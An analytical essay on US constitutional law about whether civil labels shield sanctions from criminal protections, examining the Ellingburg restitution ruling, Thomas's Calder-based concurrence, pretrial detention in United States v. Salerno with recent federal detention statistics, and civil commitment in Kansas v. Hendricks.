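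A footnote repeats the burden from *Hendricks* for statutes whose text and structure do not show an intention to punish. The challenger must give the clearest proof that the scheme is punitive enough, in purpose or effect, to negate the civil intention. Breyer and Ginsburg had both left the Court by then, and no justice objected.

Commentators disagree about how much the decision changed. Hagos (2026), in *Ellingburg and Restitution's Constitutional Reckoning*, argues that it ended a legal fiction, and that defendants now have better grounds for asking a jury to decide how much they owe and for challenging very large orders as excessive fines. Mann, in *Justices hold that restitution requirements imposed on federal convicts can't be ratcheted*, thinks the opinion "broke no new ground" and expects it to be largely forgotten. Hagos has the better case on restitution, where the lower courts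 had been divided, but Mann is right about the test itself, which Kavanaugh applied much as Rehnquist had in 1980. The ruling did not cancel Ellingburg's debt. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled against him, asked for further argument on whether the longer payment period increased his punishment.

Less than a month after the decision, the Congressional Research Service advised Congress on how to write restitution laws that avoid the problem. Most of the advice, such as applying new rules only to future crimes, is unobjectionable. The Service also pointed out that the justices left room for a civil restitution statute, although they gave no express guidance on how to write one.

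### Justice Thomas's alternative

Thomas joined Kavanaugh's opinion in full and also wrote a concurrence, which Gorsuch joined. They objected that the modern test lets a legislature decide whether the Constitution restrains it. To get Thomas's hypothetical coffee fine past the first stage, lawmakers could call it civil, put it in the civil code, announce a nonpunitive purpose, leave out any protections for the accused, and have a health agency collect the money. A challenger could still invoke the seven factors, but Thomas thought nobody could predict how judges would weigh twelve factors spread over two tests. He found that unpredictability especially unsuitable for a constitutional rule meant to give people clear notice.

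Thomas would go back to *Calder v. Bull* (1798), a dispute over a Connecticut inheritance in which the justices limited the ban on ex post facto laws to punishment for crimes. He would give those words the meaning he says they had at the time, when lawyers used "crime" for any public wrong and "punishment" for any coercive penalty that redressed it. Keeping a neighbour out of his field is a private wrong, but an injury to everybody that the state sues over is a public one, whichever code the law is in. Thomas would therefore protect people from retroactive speeding fines. He quotes a law professor's example of a $25 traffic fine that the government raises to $1,000,000 after the driver has committed the offence.

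Thomas's concurrence in the US Supreme Court's decision bears most directly on detention near its end, where he quotes Gorsuch's 2018 complaint that "civil" laws now often impose harsher penalties than criminal ones. Gorsuch's examples include the forfeiture of homes and "the power to commit persons against their will indefinitely". Thomas then urges his colleagues to consider returning to *Calder* in a future case. Yet he also wrote the majority opinion in *Hendricks*, which upheld that commitment power in Kansas and gave weight to the state's civil label. He does not say whether he would now decide *Hendricks* differently, and cites it only for the familiar point that the ban on ex post facto laws is limited to criminal punishment.

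It is unclear whether Thomas's test would cover confinement that redresses no past wrong. He writes that the inquiry will usually depend on whether the state or an injured private person enforces the law. By that shortcut, confining people who are likely to set fires would be punishment, because the state brings the case and takes away their liberty. But quarantine would be punishment too, and Thomas can hardly have meant that. His full definition requires a penalty for a public wrong, and the people likely to set fires have not committed one, so on that reading the test would not protect them.

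The Kansas statute is a harder case because it applied only to people whom the state had already charged with or convicted of a sexual offence. Kansas could say that it used the old crime only as evidence of danger, but a detainee could answer that the state was punishing him for it again. Thomas says that what matters is what a law does, not the legislature's stated goals. A judge would therefore have to look at how the confinement works, including whether its length depends on the gravity of the old offence or on the person's current risk.

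That is a better question than which code the legislature chose, but it is close to asking whether the confinement is excessive for its stated purpose, one of the seven factors Thomas wanted to abandon. Thomas also proposed the test only for the ex post facto ban, not for double jeopardy or the right to a jury, so a detainee who won on it would be protected only from retroactive laws.

### The case for deference

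Thomas is right that legislatures can manipulate labels, but there are good reasons to give labels some weight, including predictability. Kennedy wrote separately in *Halper* to warn against searching for the subjective purposes behind a proceeding. He thought most proceedings have several purposes, and that such a search would leave lawmakers guessing about how to stay within the Constitution. An official running a hearing also needs to know beforehand whether to call a jury, and she can learn this from a label in the statute.

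Regulation would also become much harder if courts treated every unpleasant sanction as criminal. A bank supervisor might need proof beyond a reasonable doubt before removing a reckless manager. In *Ward*, Stevens would have stopped the government from using an operator's own report to assess the penalty, although officials often learn of spills from such reports.

People sanctioned under a civil label still have other constitutional protections. The majority in the Supreme Court's *Hudson* decision noted that the due process and equal protection clauses already forbid irrational sanctions, and that the Eighth Amendment limits excessive civil fines. Breyer noted that Halper might have won under the Eighth Amendment. The civil label also usually limits the sanctions a legislature can authorize. Congress could let a banking agency fine Hudson and exclude him from the industry without a criminal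 trial, but it could not let the agency send him to prison.

The second stage exists to catch false labels, which partly answers Thomas. Montana called its charge on drugs a tax, and it lost. Stevens insisted in *Hudson* that the government still cannot escape double jeopardy entirely by using the word "civil." But the label helps the government win the first stage, and that win puts a heavy burden of proof on the challenger at the second.

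These arguments are much stronger for fines and licences than for confinement. A legislature gives up the power to imprison when it chooses a civil fine, but when it chooses civil commitment it can still confine people, which is most of what it wanted. It therefore gives up far less, and its choice is weaker evidence of what it meant. The ban on excessive fines does not help people who are confined, so they have to rely mainly on due process.

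## Detention before trial: United States v. Salerno

People whom the government wants to jail before trial also rely mainly on due process. In *Salerno*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether due process protects a defendant from being detained for what he might do while awaiting trial. The case concerned the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which told judges to consider whether a defendant was dangerous as well as whether he might flee. Under the previous federal law, from 1966, a judge in a non-capital case had to release a defendant on a promise or an unsecured bond unless that would not reasonably assure his return for trial. Congress passed the 1984 Act in response to what a Senate committee called "the alarming problem of crimes committed by persons on release".

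### How the Bail Reform Act works

The current version of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), requires a judge to release a newly arrested defendant on his promise to return or on an unsecured bond, unless that would leave too great a risk that he will flee or endanger someone. If it would, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that reduce the risk enough, such as a curfew, a ban on firearms, regular reports to the police or living with someone who agrees to supervise him. The judge may not set a financial condition that results in his detention. Detention is lawful only if no combination of conditions would reasonably assure both his return and other people's safety.

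A prosecutor can ask for a detention hearing if the case involves:

- a crime of violence, sex trafficking, or a terrorism offence with a maximum sentence of ten years or more;
- an offence that carries life imprisonment or death;
- a drug offence with a maximum sentence of ten years or more;
- any felony, if the defendant has two or more earlier convictions for offences of these kinds;
- any other felony that involves a child victim, a firearm or other dangerous weapon, or a failure to register as a sex offender.

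The prosecutor or the judge can also call for a hearing when there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee, obstruct justice or intimidate a witness or juror.

The hearing takes place at the defendant's first appearance unless one side asks for a delay, which is normally limited to five working days if the defendant asks and three if the prosecutor does. The defendant stays in custody during the delay. He has a right to a lawyer, whom the court appoints if he cannot afford one, and he can testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the witnesses who appear. The hearing is much less formal than a trial. There is no jury, the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, and a lawyer can "proffer" evidence, which means describing it instead of producing it.

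The judge considers the charge, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's history and character, and the danger his release would pose. To detain him as dangerous, the judge needs clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the "more likely than not" of most civil cases and the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. The judge must then set out the facts and reasons in writing. The defendant can seek review and appeal, and the courts must decide promptly.

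For some charges, such as serious drug offences, the judge must presume that no conditions of release will be enough if there is probable cause to believe that the defendant committed the offence. The defendant then has to rebut the presumption. Probable cause is a much lower standard than clear and convincing evidence, which the majority in *Salerno* relied on heavily. The majority did not discuss the presumptions.

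### Bell v. Wolfish and Schall v. Martin

The test that the majority applied to the Act came from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), a dispute about bunk beds in a federal jail in Manhattan. The jail had put two people in rooms of about 75 square feet, designed for one. Lower courts ruled that officials could impose such hardships on people awaiting trial only out of compelling necessity, because the law presumes them innocent. Writing for the majority in *Wolfish*, Rehnquist rejected this standard. He treated the presumption of innocence as a rule about proof at trial, with no bearing on a detainee's rights before the trial begins.

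Due process still forbade punishment before conviction, so Rehnquist needed a test for punishment. He quoted all seven *Mendoza-Martinez* factors, then explained that, unless officials had expressed an intention to punish, whether a restriction was punishment would generally depend on whether it was rationally connected to some other purpose and whether it was excessive for that purpose. Chaining a detainee in a dungeon might ensure that he appeared at trial, but officials have so many gentler ways of doing this that a court would infer an intention to punish. Sharing a room was far milder, and nearly all the detainees left within 60 days.

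Marshall objected in dissent that Rehnquist had shortened the list of factors within a few lines of quoting it, dropping restraint and historical treatment, which would have directed attention to what was happening to the detainees. Marshall thought that almost any restriction, even chains, has some rational connection to running a secure jail. He would have asked whether the government's reasons outweighed the harm to the detainee, regardless of what the restriction was called.

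*Bell* did not settle whether the government could detain people because they were dangerous. The only reason given for holding the detainees was to ensure they appeared at trial, and Rehnquist left open in a footnote whether other reasons could justify detention. Five years later, in *Schall v. Martin* (1984), the Court accepted crime prevention as a reason for detaining juveniles. New York allowed judges to hold a juvenile arrested on any charge if he might commit a crime before his case ended.

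The New York scheme was mild compared with an adult jail. The *Reply Brief for the United States* in *Salerno* summarised its time limits as a hearing on probable cause within three days, then at most fourteen more days of detention. Cardinale and Homan, in *Brief for Respondent, Anthony Salerno*, added that most of the juveniles stayed in non-secure halfway houses. The rest lived in dormitories, wore their own clothes and attended classes and counselling.

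### The case against Salerno and Cafaro

On 21 March 1986, federal authorities arrested Salerno and Cafaro on a 29-count indictment for racketeering, fraud, extortion and illegal gambling. The alleged acts of racketeering included conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors asked the judge to detain both men, arguing that no conditions of release would keep other people safe.

At the hearing the prosecutors made a detailed proffer, based largely on wiretapped conversations. They described Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family, part of the American Mafia, and Cafaro as one of its captains. Two trial witnesses would testify that Salerno had personally taken part in two murder conspiracies. Salerno attacked the witnesses' credibility and offered character witnesses and a doctor's letter about a serious illness. Cafaro called no witnesses and dismissed the recordings as "tough talk". The judge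 ordered both men held. He reasoned that the family's illegal businesses would fail without constant attention, so its leaders had a strong incentive to keep running them as before, including through beatings and murder.

By the time the justices heard the case in January 1987, Cafaro was out of jail and working for the government as an informant. A jury had convicted Salerno on unrelated charges, and he had been sentenced to 100 years in prison. The judge in that case left his bail status unchanged, apparently with the government's agreement, so the pretrial order remained the only authority for holding him. Marshall pointed out that bail after such a sentence requires clear and convincing evidence that the prisoner is not dangerous, so on his reading Salerno was officially safe to release in that case even while he was being detained as dangerous under the pretrial order.

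Marshall thought these facts cast serious doubt on whether the Court still had a live dispute to decide. Stevens suspected that the government was more interested in a test case than in any threat from the two men. The majority responded in a footnote that addressed only Salerno, saying he was still in jail under the pretrial order.

### Why the majority called detention regulatory

Rehnquist wrote for six justices. He argued that detention under the Act was not punishment because Congress had not intended to punish anyone, preventing danger was a legitimate alternative purpose, and the detention was not excessive for that purpose.

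His evidence of Congress's intent was the Senate committee's report, which presented detention as a solution to crime by people on release. Cardinale and Homan accepted that the report gave a regulatory reason, but they thought the committee had worded it carefully because it expected a court challenge. They preferred the Senate debate, in which Senator Mitchell had proposed a tighter limit on the length of detention. He complained that his opponents kept warning that the amendment would "turn a guilty man loose". The remark suggests that some senators regarded defendants as guilty already. But it is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole intended, and a court that defers to a civil label was unlikely to prefer it to a formal report.

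Rehnquist addressed the legitimacy of preventing danger in one sentence, writing that there was "no doubt" about it and citing *Schall*. Marshall challenged this step with his example of a curfew for unemployed people, and the majority did not answer it. Its best reply would be that the curfew is excessive because it would apply to unemployed people whether or not anyone had shown that they were dangerous. That reply saves the majority's argument, but the argument then depends almost entirely on whether a restriction is excessive.

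Salerno's lawyers also objected more broadly that locking people up to prevent crime has always been one of the purposes of punishment. The government called this a faulty syllogism, because prison incapacitates the people it punishes, but not every measure that incapacitates someone is a punishment. That logic is correct, but a court still needs a way to identify which measures are punishment. For that, the majority again had to rely on whether the detention was excessive.

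Rehnquist gave four reasons for finding that it was not:

1. The Act reached only "the most serious of crimes".
2. The defendant got a prompt hearing.
3. The Speedy Trial Act, which sets deadlines for federal prosecutions, limited how long detention could last.
4. The Act required jailers to keep detainees apart from convicted prisoners where practicable.

The prompt hearing is the strongest of these because the statute sets short, exact deadlines. The limit on offences was real in 1987 but has weakened. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added terrorism offences to the list in 2004 and sex trafficking in 2008. In 2006 it added any felony involving a child victim, a weapon or a failure to register as a sex offender, though the last is hardly among the most serious crimes.

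Rehnquist called the Speedy Trial Act's time limits "stringent". Cardinale and Homan had shown that they were much looser than they looked, because the Act does not count many kinds of delay, including any that a judge allows in the interests of justice. They cited one defendant who had spent fourteen months in detention and whose trial was still eight months away, and an official count of 307 defendants held for more than 151 days in the year to June 1985. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were detained in total. But the comparison with *Schall* is awkward for the majority, since New York could hold a juvenile for only seventeen days.

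Congress had also rejected a proposal to shorten the basic limit for detained defendants from 90 days to 60. Salerno's lawyers saw this as a sign of punitive intent. The government answered that a flexible limit is still a limit. This probably rebuts the charge of bad motive, but is less convincing as an answer to the charge of excess.

Cardinale and Homan said that separate housing had generally made conditions worse for detainees. Many jails kept them apart by putting them in segregation cells for 23 hours a day. Because they had not been convicted, they also had no access to the work and rehabilitation programmes available to prisoners. Rehnquist considered only the conditions that the Act "envisioned". This was a reasonable approach to a facial challenge, but it meant that actual jail conditions could not help the two defendants.

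### The five factors the majority left out

After addressing intent, the majority relied only on the last two *Mendoza-Martinez* factors. Salerno's lawyers had argued that the other five favoured him. Detention is a severe restraint, and the Act applies to conduct that is already criminal, whether that means the crime charged or the crimes the judge fears the defendant will commit.

The rest of the list is more debatable. Judges have long held defendants who might flee, but Marshall quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who in 1950 described imprisonment for predicted crimes as "unprecedented in this country". Whether detention serves the aims of punishment depends on whether incapacitation counts as one of them. The lawyers' argument on scienter was weak, because the judge at a detention hearing does not have to find that the defendant had a guilty mind. Applying the full list would therefore have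 made the case closer, but Salerno could still have lost.

Cardinale and Homan also had a good argument against using the short version of the test at all. In *Bell* nobody disputed that the government could hold the detainees, so the justices had to assess only the conditions of their detention. Whether to lock someone up in the first place is a much more serious question, and the lawyers argued that it calls for much stricter review. Rehnquist used the same two factors to assess the detention itself and did not discuss the difference.

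### Public safety against liberty

Rehnquist still had to answer the court of appeals' view that due process forbids detaining people as dangerous, even when the detention is regulatory. Salerno's lawyers described due process as a wall and argued that no government interest, however strong, could justify imprisoning a competent adult for crimes he had not committed.

Rehnquist conceded that the government generally may not detain people before a court finds them guilty, but he listed many exceptions. The government may hold enemy aliens in wartime, people a governor considers dangerous during an insurrection, foreigners awaiting deportation, and people with mental illness who endanger others. It may also hold dangerous defendants who are unfit to stand trial, juveniles under *Schall*, people the police have just arrested, and defendants who might flee or threaten witnesses. He concluded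 that the Act was not entirely new and that the justices should judge it as they had judged these other laws, by weighing public safety against liberty.

The defence argued that none of these exceptions covered an ordinary adult in peacetime, because each involved an emergency, someone with a reduced capacity or a special legal status, or a need to protect the trial. The government replied that Salerno had invented the category of "competent adult citizens" to avoid the precedents. It also asked why judges could detain a defendant to protect the trial but not to protect the people trials are meant to serve.

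Rehnquist's list of exceptions shows that the ban on detention without conviction is not absolute. It is weaker support for the Act, because most of the exceptions have a reason that does not apply to Salerno. A person with a severe mental illness, for example, may be unable to control what he does, whereas the government described Salerno as dangerous precisely because he was shrewd and self-controlled. Rehnquist therefore had to weigh the interests to establish that detention under the Act was also permissible.

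Rehnquist called the government's interest in preventing crime by people under arrest compelling. He argued that it was stronger here than in *Schall* because the Act covered only particular serious offences, rather than any charge. Congress had found that people arrested for those offences were far more likely to be dangerous after arrest. The government also had to show probable cause for the charge and then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would be enough to protect others. Rehnquist called the defendant's liberty fundamental, but held that it could give way when the government proved "an identified and articulable threat" to a person or the community.

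The two men's lawyers also attacked the Act's procedures, complaining of vague standards, hearsay evidence and too little notice of what a defendant had to answer. Rehnquist replied briefly that because the challenge was facial, the procedures had to be adequate only for "at least some" defendants. He thought the right to a lawyer, the standard of proof and the written reasons met that test. He also repeated the view in *Schall* that predicting crime is not inherently impossible, but he cited no evidence about how often judges' predictions are right, a serious omission when a person's liberty depends on them.

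### Why the charge matters

Marshall's most important argument, which Brennan joined, concerned a defendant who is detained on clear and convincing evidence that he is dangerous, then acquitted. The government has to release him, even if it still has the same evidence. Yet the law considered him just as innocent before trial. The only change is that he no longer faces a charge, so the charge must have made the detention lawful. Marshall concluded that the Act treats an unproven accusation as evidence that the defendant will soon commit some other crime.

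Justice Marshall, dissenting, accepted that a charge gives the government power to hold a trial, and therefore to make sure that the defendant attends and does not tamper with witnesses. But he argued that preventing unrelated crimes has nothing to do with holding the trial.

The majority did not address the acquitted defendant, but its reasoning suggests a partial answer. A charge is necessary for detention but not sufficient, because the government must prove danger separately. The government gave a fuller answer in its brief. It argued that requiring a charge limits detention to a small group and to the period before trial, and that detention deals with a problem that exists only because fair trials take time to prepare. It also conceded that a law for imprisoning "dangerous" people outside the criminal process would raise serious constitutional difficulties.

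This explains why detention must stop when the jury acquits, but not why a person facing a charge should have less protection than an equally dangerous person who faces none. Scholars still argue about why the law singles out defendants. Stevens raised the same objection in a separate dissent. He argued that if Salerno and Cafaro were a danger to the public, they were a danger before the grand jury indicted them and would remain one if a jury acquitted them. He thought a judge should give the indictment no weight in deciding whether someone is dangerous.

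Stevens would not go as far as Marshall. He found it hard to accept that the government could never detain someone who was virtually certain to kill a group of innocent people in the immediate future. Such an emergency power would not depend on a charge. His approach would have freed Salerno from the pretrial order, but it could also permit the brief detention of people not accused of any crime, which the Bail Reform Act does not. The majority's reliance on charges is hard to justify in principle, but it protects people who have not been charged.

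Cafaro's release is harder to defend. In 1986 the government persuaded a judge that no conditions could make it safe to release him. That October he agreed to work undercover, and the government consented to his release on a personal bond of $1 million, officially for medical treatment. The government told the justices about the treatment but not about the bond or the undercover work. Marshall thought that the threat had "apparently vanished" once Cafaro became useful, and that this showed how the government could use detention to pressure people into cooperating.

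A more innocent explanation is that a captain who has secretly changed sides has much less reason to carry on the family's business, and his handlers will be watching him. But then at least one arrangement could make his release acceptable, and the government had earlier denied that any could. His case shows that a finding of danger may depend on facts the prosecution controls, though one man's case cannot show how often prosecutors use detention as leverage and could not win a facial challenge.

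### Excessive bail

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive bail, and Salerno's lawyers argued that refusing bail was like setting it infinitely high. They relied on *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), where the Court had held that bail is excessive if it is higher than necessary to bring the defendant to trial. Rehnquist replied that the clause does not say whether bail must be available at all. *Stack* concerned defendants who already had a right to bail. In *Carlson v. Landon* (1952), the Court had allowed the government to hold foreigners without bail as a danger to national security while it decided whether to deport them. Whether bail is excessive depends on the government's purpose, so when Congress has a compelling purpose other than preventing flight, the Eighth Amendment does not require release.

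Marshall answered that a defendant stays in jail whether the judge sets bail at $1 billion or refuses to set it. If the clause forbids only the impossible sum, a judge can avoid violating the clause by refusing bail. This is a strong objection to the majority's reading of the text, but Rehnquist's argument about purpose does not depend on that reading. He said the Act would be valid even if the clause did limit Congress's power to deny bail. The dispute is therefore about whether preventing future crime is a proper reason for detention.

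### How limited the exception is

Rehnquist concluded that "liberty is the norm" and that detention before trial is "the carefully limited exception". In the year to 30 September 2025, however, federal judges released only 17,716 of 74,314 defendants, and the other 76.2% stayed in custody until their cases ended (U.S. Courts, *Pretrial Services Release and Detention*). A year earlier, the share detained throughout was 71.7% (U.S. Courts, *Pretrial Services Release and Detention*, 2025). In 1994, by contrast, 60.6% of federal defendants gained release at some point before their cases ended (Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, *Pretrial release and detention status of Federal defendants in U.S. District Courts*, 1996).

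The mix of cases has changed since 1994, so these figures do not show that judges have become that much stricter. About half of the defendants in 2025 were in what the courts call "illegal alien" cases, and judges released fewer than 2% of them. Without those cases, the share never released falls to 53.9%, according to the U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Services Release and Detention, Excluding Illegal Alien Cases*. If immigration cases are excluded instead, the share is 61.3%, according to the U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Services Release and Detention, Excluding Immigration Cases*.

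These figures don't separate defendants whom judges considered dangerous from those who might flee, so they cannot show how often judges use the power that *Salerno* upheld. Rehnquist's phrase "carefully limited" can fairly be read as describing the legal conditions for detention rather than the number of people who meet them, but on that reading the limit guarantees very little about how many people the government detains. Prosecutors do not reserve their requests for a small group. Even outside immigration cases, they favoured detention in 68.3% of the cases in which they made a recommendation, according to the U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Services Recommendations Made For Initial Pretrial Release Excluding Immigration Cases*. The courts' own pretrial officers did so in 55.8%.

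The place of arrest seems to matter a great deal too. Excluding "illegal alien" cases, 84.7% of defendants in eastern Tennessee never got out before their cases ended, compared with 16.7% in western Arkansas. Some districts have more serious cases than others, but the same statute applies in both, and such a wide gap suggests that local habits play a part.

Detention also lasts much longer than in the cases Rehnquist relied on. The U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Services Detention Summary* reports an average of 317 days and a median of 223 for the year to September 2025, down from 353 and 252 the year before (*Pretrial Services Detention Summary*, 2025). The median is still about thirteen times the maximum in *Schall* and nearly four times the 60 days within which almost everyone left the jail in *Bell*. In the district that includes Brooklyn, the average was 1,173 days.

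The courts do not say which days they count, and the totals may include time between conviction and sentencing. Some of the delay also helps defendants, who need time to prepare. But the Speedy Trial Act was one of Rehnquist's four reasons for finding that detention was not excessive, and it does not keep detention short. He left open the question of when a long detention becomes punishment, which could therefore arise for thousands of people a year.

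## Confinement after a sentence: Kansas v. Hendricks

Pretrial detention ends when the criminal case does. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), ten years after *Salerno*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered confinement with no fixed end. Kansas wanted to keep Leroy Hendricks, who had a long record of molesting children, confined after he had served his prison term. The Court ruled five to four that this confinement would not be punishment.

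### The Kansas Act

In July 1993 Donald Ray Gideon, a convicted rapist who had recently left prison, abducted, raped and murdered Stephanie Schmidt, a student. In *Twenty Years After Kansas v. Hendricks*, Koehle thinks the murder probably led to the Sexually Violent Predator Act, which the Kansas legislature passed in 1994. Legislators modeled the act closely on a 1990 Washington state law.

Kansas could already commit people with mental illness, but only if they lacked the capacity to make an informed decision about treatment. In the new Act's preamble, legislators described a small and very dangerous group whom that law did not cover. These offenders, they wrote, had "anti-social personality features" that existing treatments did not help, and would need very long-term care.

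The Act applied to a person charged with or convicted of a sexually violent offence if a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder made him likely to commit predatory acts of sexual violence. A mental abnormality, which is a legal term rather than a psychiatric diagnosis, meant a condition affecting the emotions or the will that predisposed him to such offences and made him a menace to others. The state's main expert at Hendricks's trial, the psychologist Charles Befort, agreed that the definition was circular, since it defines the condition by the behaviour that the condition is then used to predict.

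Prosecutors could use the Act against four groups:

- prisoners serving time for a sexually violent offence and due for release;
- people charged with such an offence but unfit to stand trial;
- people found not guilty by reason of insanity;
- people found not guilty because a mental disease or defect had prevented them from forming the necessary intent.

Under the original version of the Kansas act, the prison notified the local prosecutor 60 days before releasing someone who might qualify for commitment, and the prosecutor had 45 days to file a petition. If a judge found probable cause, the man went to a secure facility for evaluation. A trial followed, with a jury if either side or the judge wanted one. The state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the Bail Reform Act's "clear and convincing evidence". It also had to pay for a lawyer and an expert if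 the man could not afford them. If the state won, its social services department held him for "control, care and treatment" until he was safe to release.

A judge reviewed each case every year. According to the Kansas Supreme Court's *In re the Care & Treatment of Hendricks* (1996), the judge first decided whether there was probable cause to believe that the detainee had changed enough to be safe. If so, the state had to prove again, beyond a reasonable doubt, that he was dangerous. The head of the department could also authorize him to petition for release at any time. He could petition without that approval, but the court thought the restrictions on doing so made release improbable.

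Kansas has since made release harder. The Kansas Legislature's *Supplemental Note on House Substitute for Senate Bill No. 671* (1998) describes a proposal, known as "Stephanie's Law", to release people in three stages instead of all at once. The present rules, in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Examination of mental condition of committed persons*, require the detainee to show probable cause at a yearly hearing. His lawyer may attend the hearing, but he may not. If he does not take part in his treatment plan, the judge must presume that he cannot show probable cause. Under a ruling published by the Kansas Courts, the judge must resolve conflicting evidence in the detainee's favour, which makes his burden somewhat lighter. If he wins release, he must still pass through two supervised stages, and he cannot seek final discharge until he has gone at least five years without breaking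 the conditions of his treatment plan.

### The first commitment

Hendricks was 60 when he became the first person against whom Kansas used the Act. His record began in 1955, when he exposed himself to two girls, and he had spent about half the years since then in prisons or psychiatric institutions. In 1965 a state hospital discharged him as "safe to be at large", the phrase Kansas later used as its standard for release. He soon assaulted two more children. After another prison term, he abused his stepdaughter and stepson for about four years.

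In 1984 Hendricks pleaded guilty to taking indecent liberties with two 13-year-old boys. Under the plea bargain, prosecutors dropped a third count, recommended the minimum sentence of 5 to 20 years, and agreed not to invoke a habitual criminal law that could have tripled that sentence. He served nearly ten years. Weeks before he was due to move to a halfway house in September 1994, the district attorney filed a petition to commit him.

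On his lawyer's advice, Hendricks refused to take part in the hospital's evaluation. The trial judge ruled that the Act was civil, so Hendricks had no privilege against self-incrimination, and ordered him to cooperate with a second evaluation. The state then called him as its own witness. He agreed that he was a paedophile and was not cured. He said that when he got "stressed out" he could not control the urge to molest children, and that the only sure way to stop was "to die". The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court later relied heavily on this testimony to show that he could not control himself. The ruling that the Act was civil had therefore affected the evidence before any appeal court reviewed that ruling.

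The expert evidence was less clear. Befort thought Hendricks was likely to offend again, but testified that he was neither mentally ill nor suffering from a personality disorder. He counted paedophilia as a "mental abnormality" on his own reading of the Act, which he admitted was open to debate. William Logan, a psychiatrist who testified for Hendricks, reported studies in which 10 to 40 per cent of untreated sex offenders and 3 to 37.5 per cent of treated ones offended again. Logan thought nobody could predict whether a given individual was more likely than not to reoffend. The highest of these rates is below half, so the case against Hendricks depended mostly on his own record and words. The jury unanimously found against him.

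The Kansas Supreme Court struck the Act down, holding that due process allows a state to commit people only if they are both dangerous and mentally ill, and that a "mental abnormality" was not a mental illness. It relied mainly on *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Terry Foucha, acquitted of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity, had recovered from a psychosis that drugs had probably caused, but Louisiana kept him in hospital because his antisocial personality might make him dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Foucha and warned that Louisiana's reasoning would also allow a state to hold any convicted criminal with a personality disorder after his prison term, which is very close to what Kansas then did.

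The Kansas judges added that prosecutors could have protected the public in 1984 by seeking a longer sentence. Justice Lockett wrote in a concurrence that the state could lawfully have imprisoned Hendricks until he died.

### Due process

Justice Thomas wrote the majority opinion reversing the Kansas court. He agreed that danger alone is ordinarily not enough for indefinite commitment, and that a state must also prove something else, such as mental illness. But he did not require the term "mental illness" itself, because psychiatrists disagree about what it covers and legislatures have long written their own definitions of medical terms. The condition had to make it difficult, if not impossible, for a person to control his dangerous behaviour. Hendricks's admissions and his diagnosis met this requirement.

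Breyer, Stevens and Souter dissented on other grounds but agreed that Kansas could class Hendricks as mentally ill and dangerous. Ginsburg did not join that part of the dissent. So no justice accepted the Kansas court's objection, the only one that court had decided.

Lack of control could also distinguish Hendricks's case from *Foucha*, though Thomas did not explain why Foucha's antisocial personality had been insufficient. The distinction works for Hendricks, who described his urges as uncontrollable. It is less convincing for the people described in the Act's preamble, because that description would also have fitted Foucha. In *In re Care and Treatment of Crane*, the Kansas Supreme Court later required a finding that the detainee could not control his dangerous behaviour. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2002 and required only proof of serious difficulty in controlling behaviour.

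### The majority's reasons

Thomas then considered whether the confinement was punishment, starting with how Kansas had labeled it. The state had put the Act in its probate code, among the laws on the care of mentally ill people, and had called the process "civil commitment", so Hendricks needed the clearest proof that it was punitive.

Thomas found that the Act was not retributive, because Kansas used past crimes only as evidence of a person's mental condition and future danger. Kansas could also commit people whom a court had excused from criminal responsibility, which would make little sense if the purpose were to blame them. This argument is good for people acquitted as insane but weaker for Hendricks, since the Act could not reach an equally dangerous man who had never been charged or convicted. Still, a past offence is better evidence of danger than a private urge, and Breyer accepted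 in his dissent that requiring a charge or conviction might screen out people who had shown no real sign of being dangerous.

The Act also had no scienter requirement, so a jury deciding whether a person had an abnormality did not have to find that he had acted with criminal intent. Thomas took this as further evidence that Kansas was not seeking retribution.

He also thought the Act could not be meant to deter, because people who cannot control themselves are unlikely to respond to a threat of confinement. That is plausible for the people it confines, but the Act could also deter offenders who do have self-control, since they might fear that a jury would one day decide they did not.

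Kansas had told the Court that people committed under the Act lived in essentially the same conditions as other involuntary patients in the state mental institution. Nobody argued that Kansas was punishing those patients, so Thomas found it hard to conclude that it was punishing Hendricks. He accepted that the Act restrained people, but cited *Salerno*'s statement that detention is not automatically punishment. States had long confined people who were mentally ill and dangerous, and if confinement to protect the public were always punishment, every civil commitment would be punishment.

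Hendricks objected that he might never be released. Thomas answered that the length of the confinement depended on how long Hendricks remained dangerous. A prison sentence reflects the seriousness of a past crime, while Hendricks was entitled to leave as soon as a court found him safe. This is the majority's best reason for distinguishing the two kinds of confinement. Thomas added that one proceeding could authorize at most a year of confinement, after which the state would have to prove its case again beyond a reasonable doubt.

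That last point seems to overstate the protection. According to the Kansas judges, the state had to prove danger again only if a judge first found probable cause to think the detainee had changed. A man whose condition stayed the same could remain in hospital year after year without a second trial. In principle, how long he was held would still depend on whether he was dangerous, but a jury would have assessed that danger only once.

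Hendricks also argued that the jury and the standard of proof showed his trial was really criminal. Thomas rejected this argument, relying on *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), where the Court had rejected a similar one about an Illinois law for sexually dangerous people. The rejection seems right, because otherwise a state could make its law safer from challenge by giving detainees fewer protections. But it makes the evidence at the first stage of the test rather one-sided, because leaving out criminal safeguards helps show that a law is civil, even though including them did not show that the Kansas Act was criminal.

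### Treatment and the comparison with quarantine

The remaining argument was that Kansas offered no real treatment, so the hospital was little more than a second prison. The Kansas Supreme Court had written that treatment was "incidental, at best" and "all but nonexistent". Thomas thought this passage had two possible readings and that Kansas would win under either.

Hendricks may have been untreatable. If so, Thomas compared him to someone with an incurable and highly contagious disease. A state that quarantines such a patient is not punishing her, even though doctors cannot treat her. If commitment were lawful only where treatment existed, a state would have to release dangerous people with severe mental illness simply because they could not be treated.

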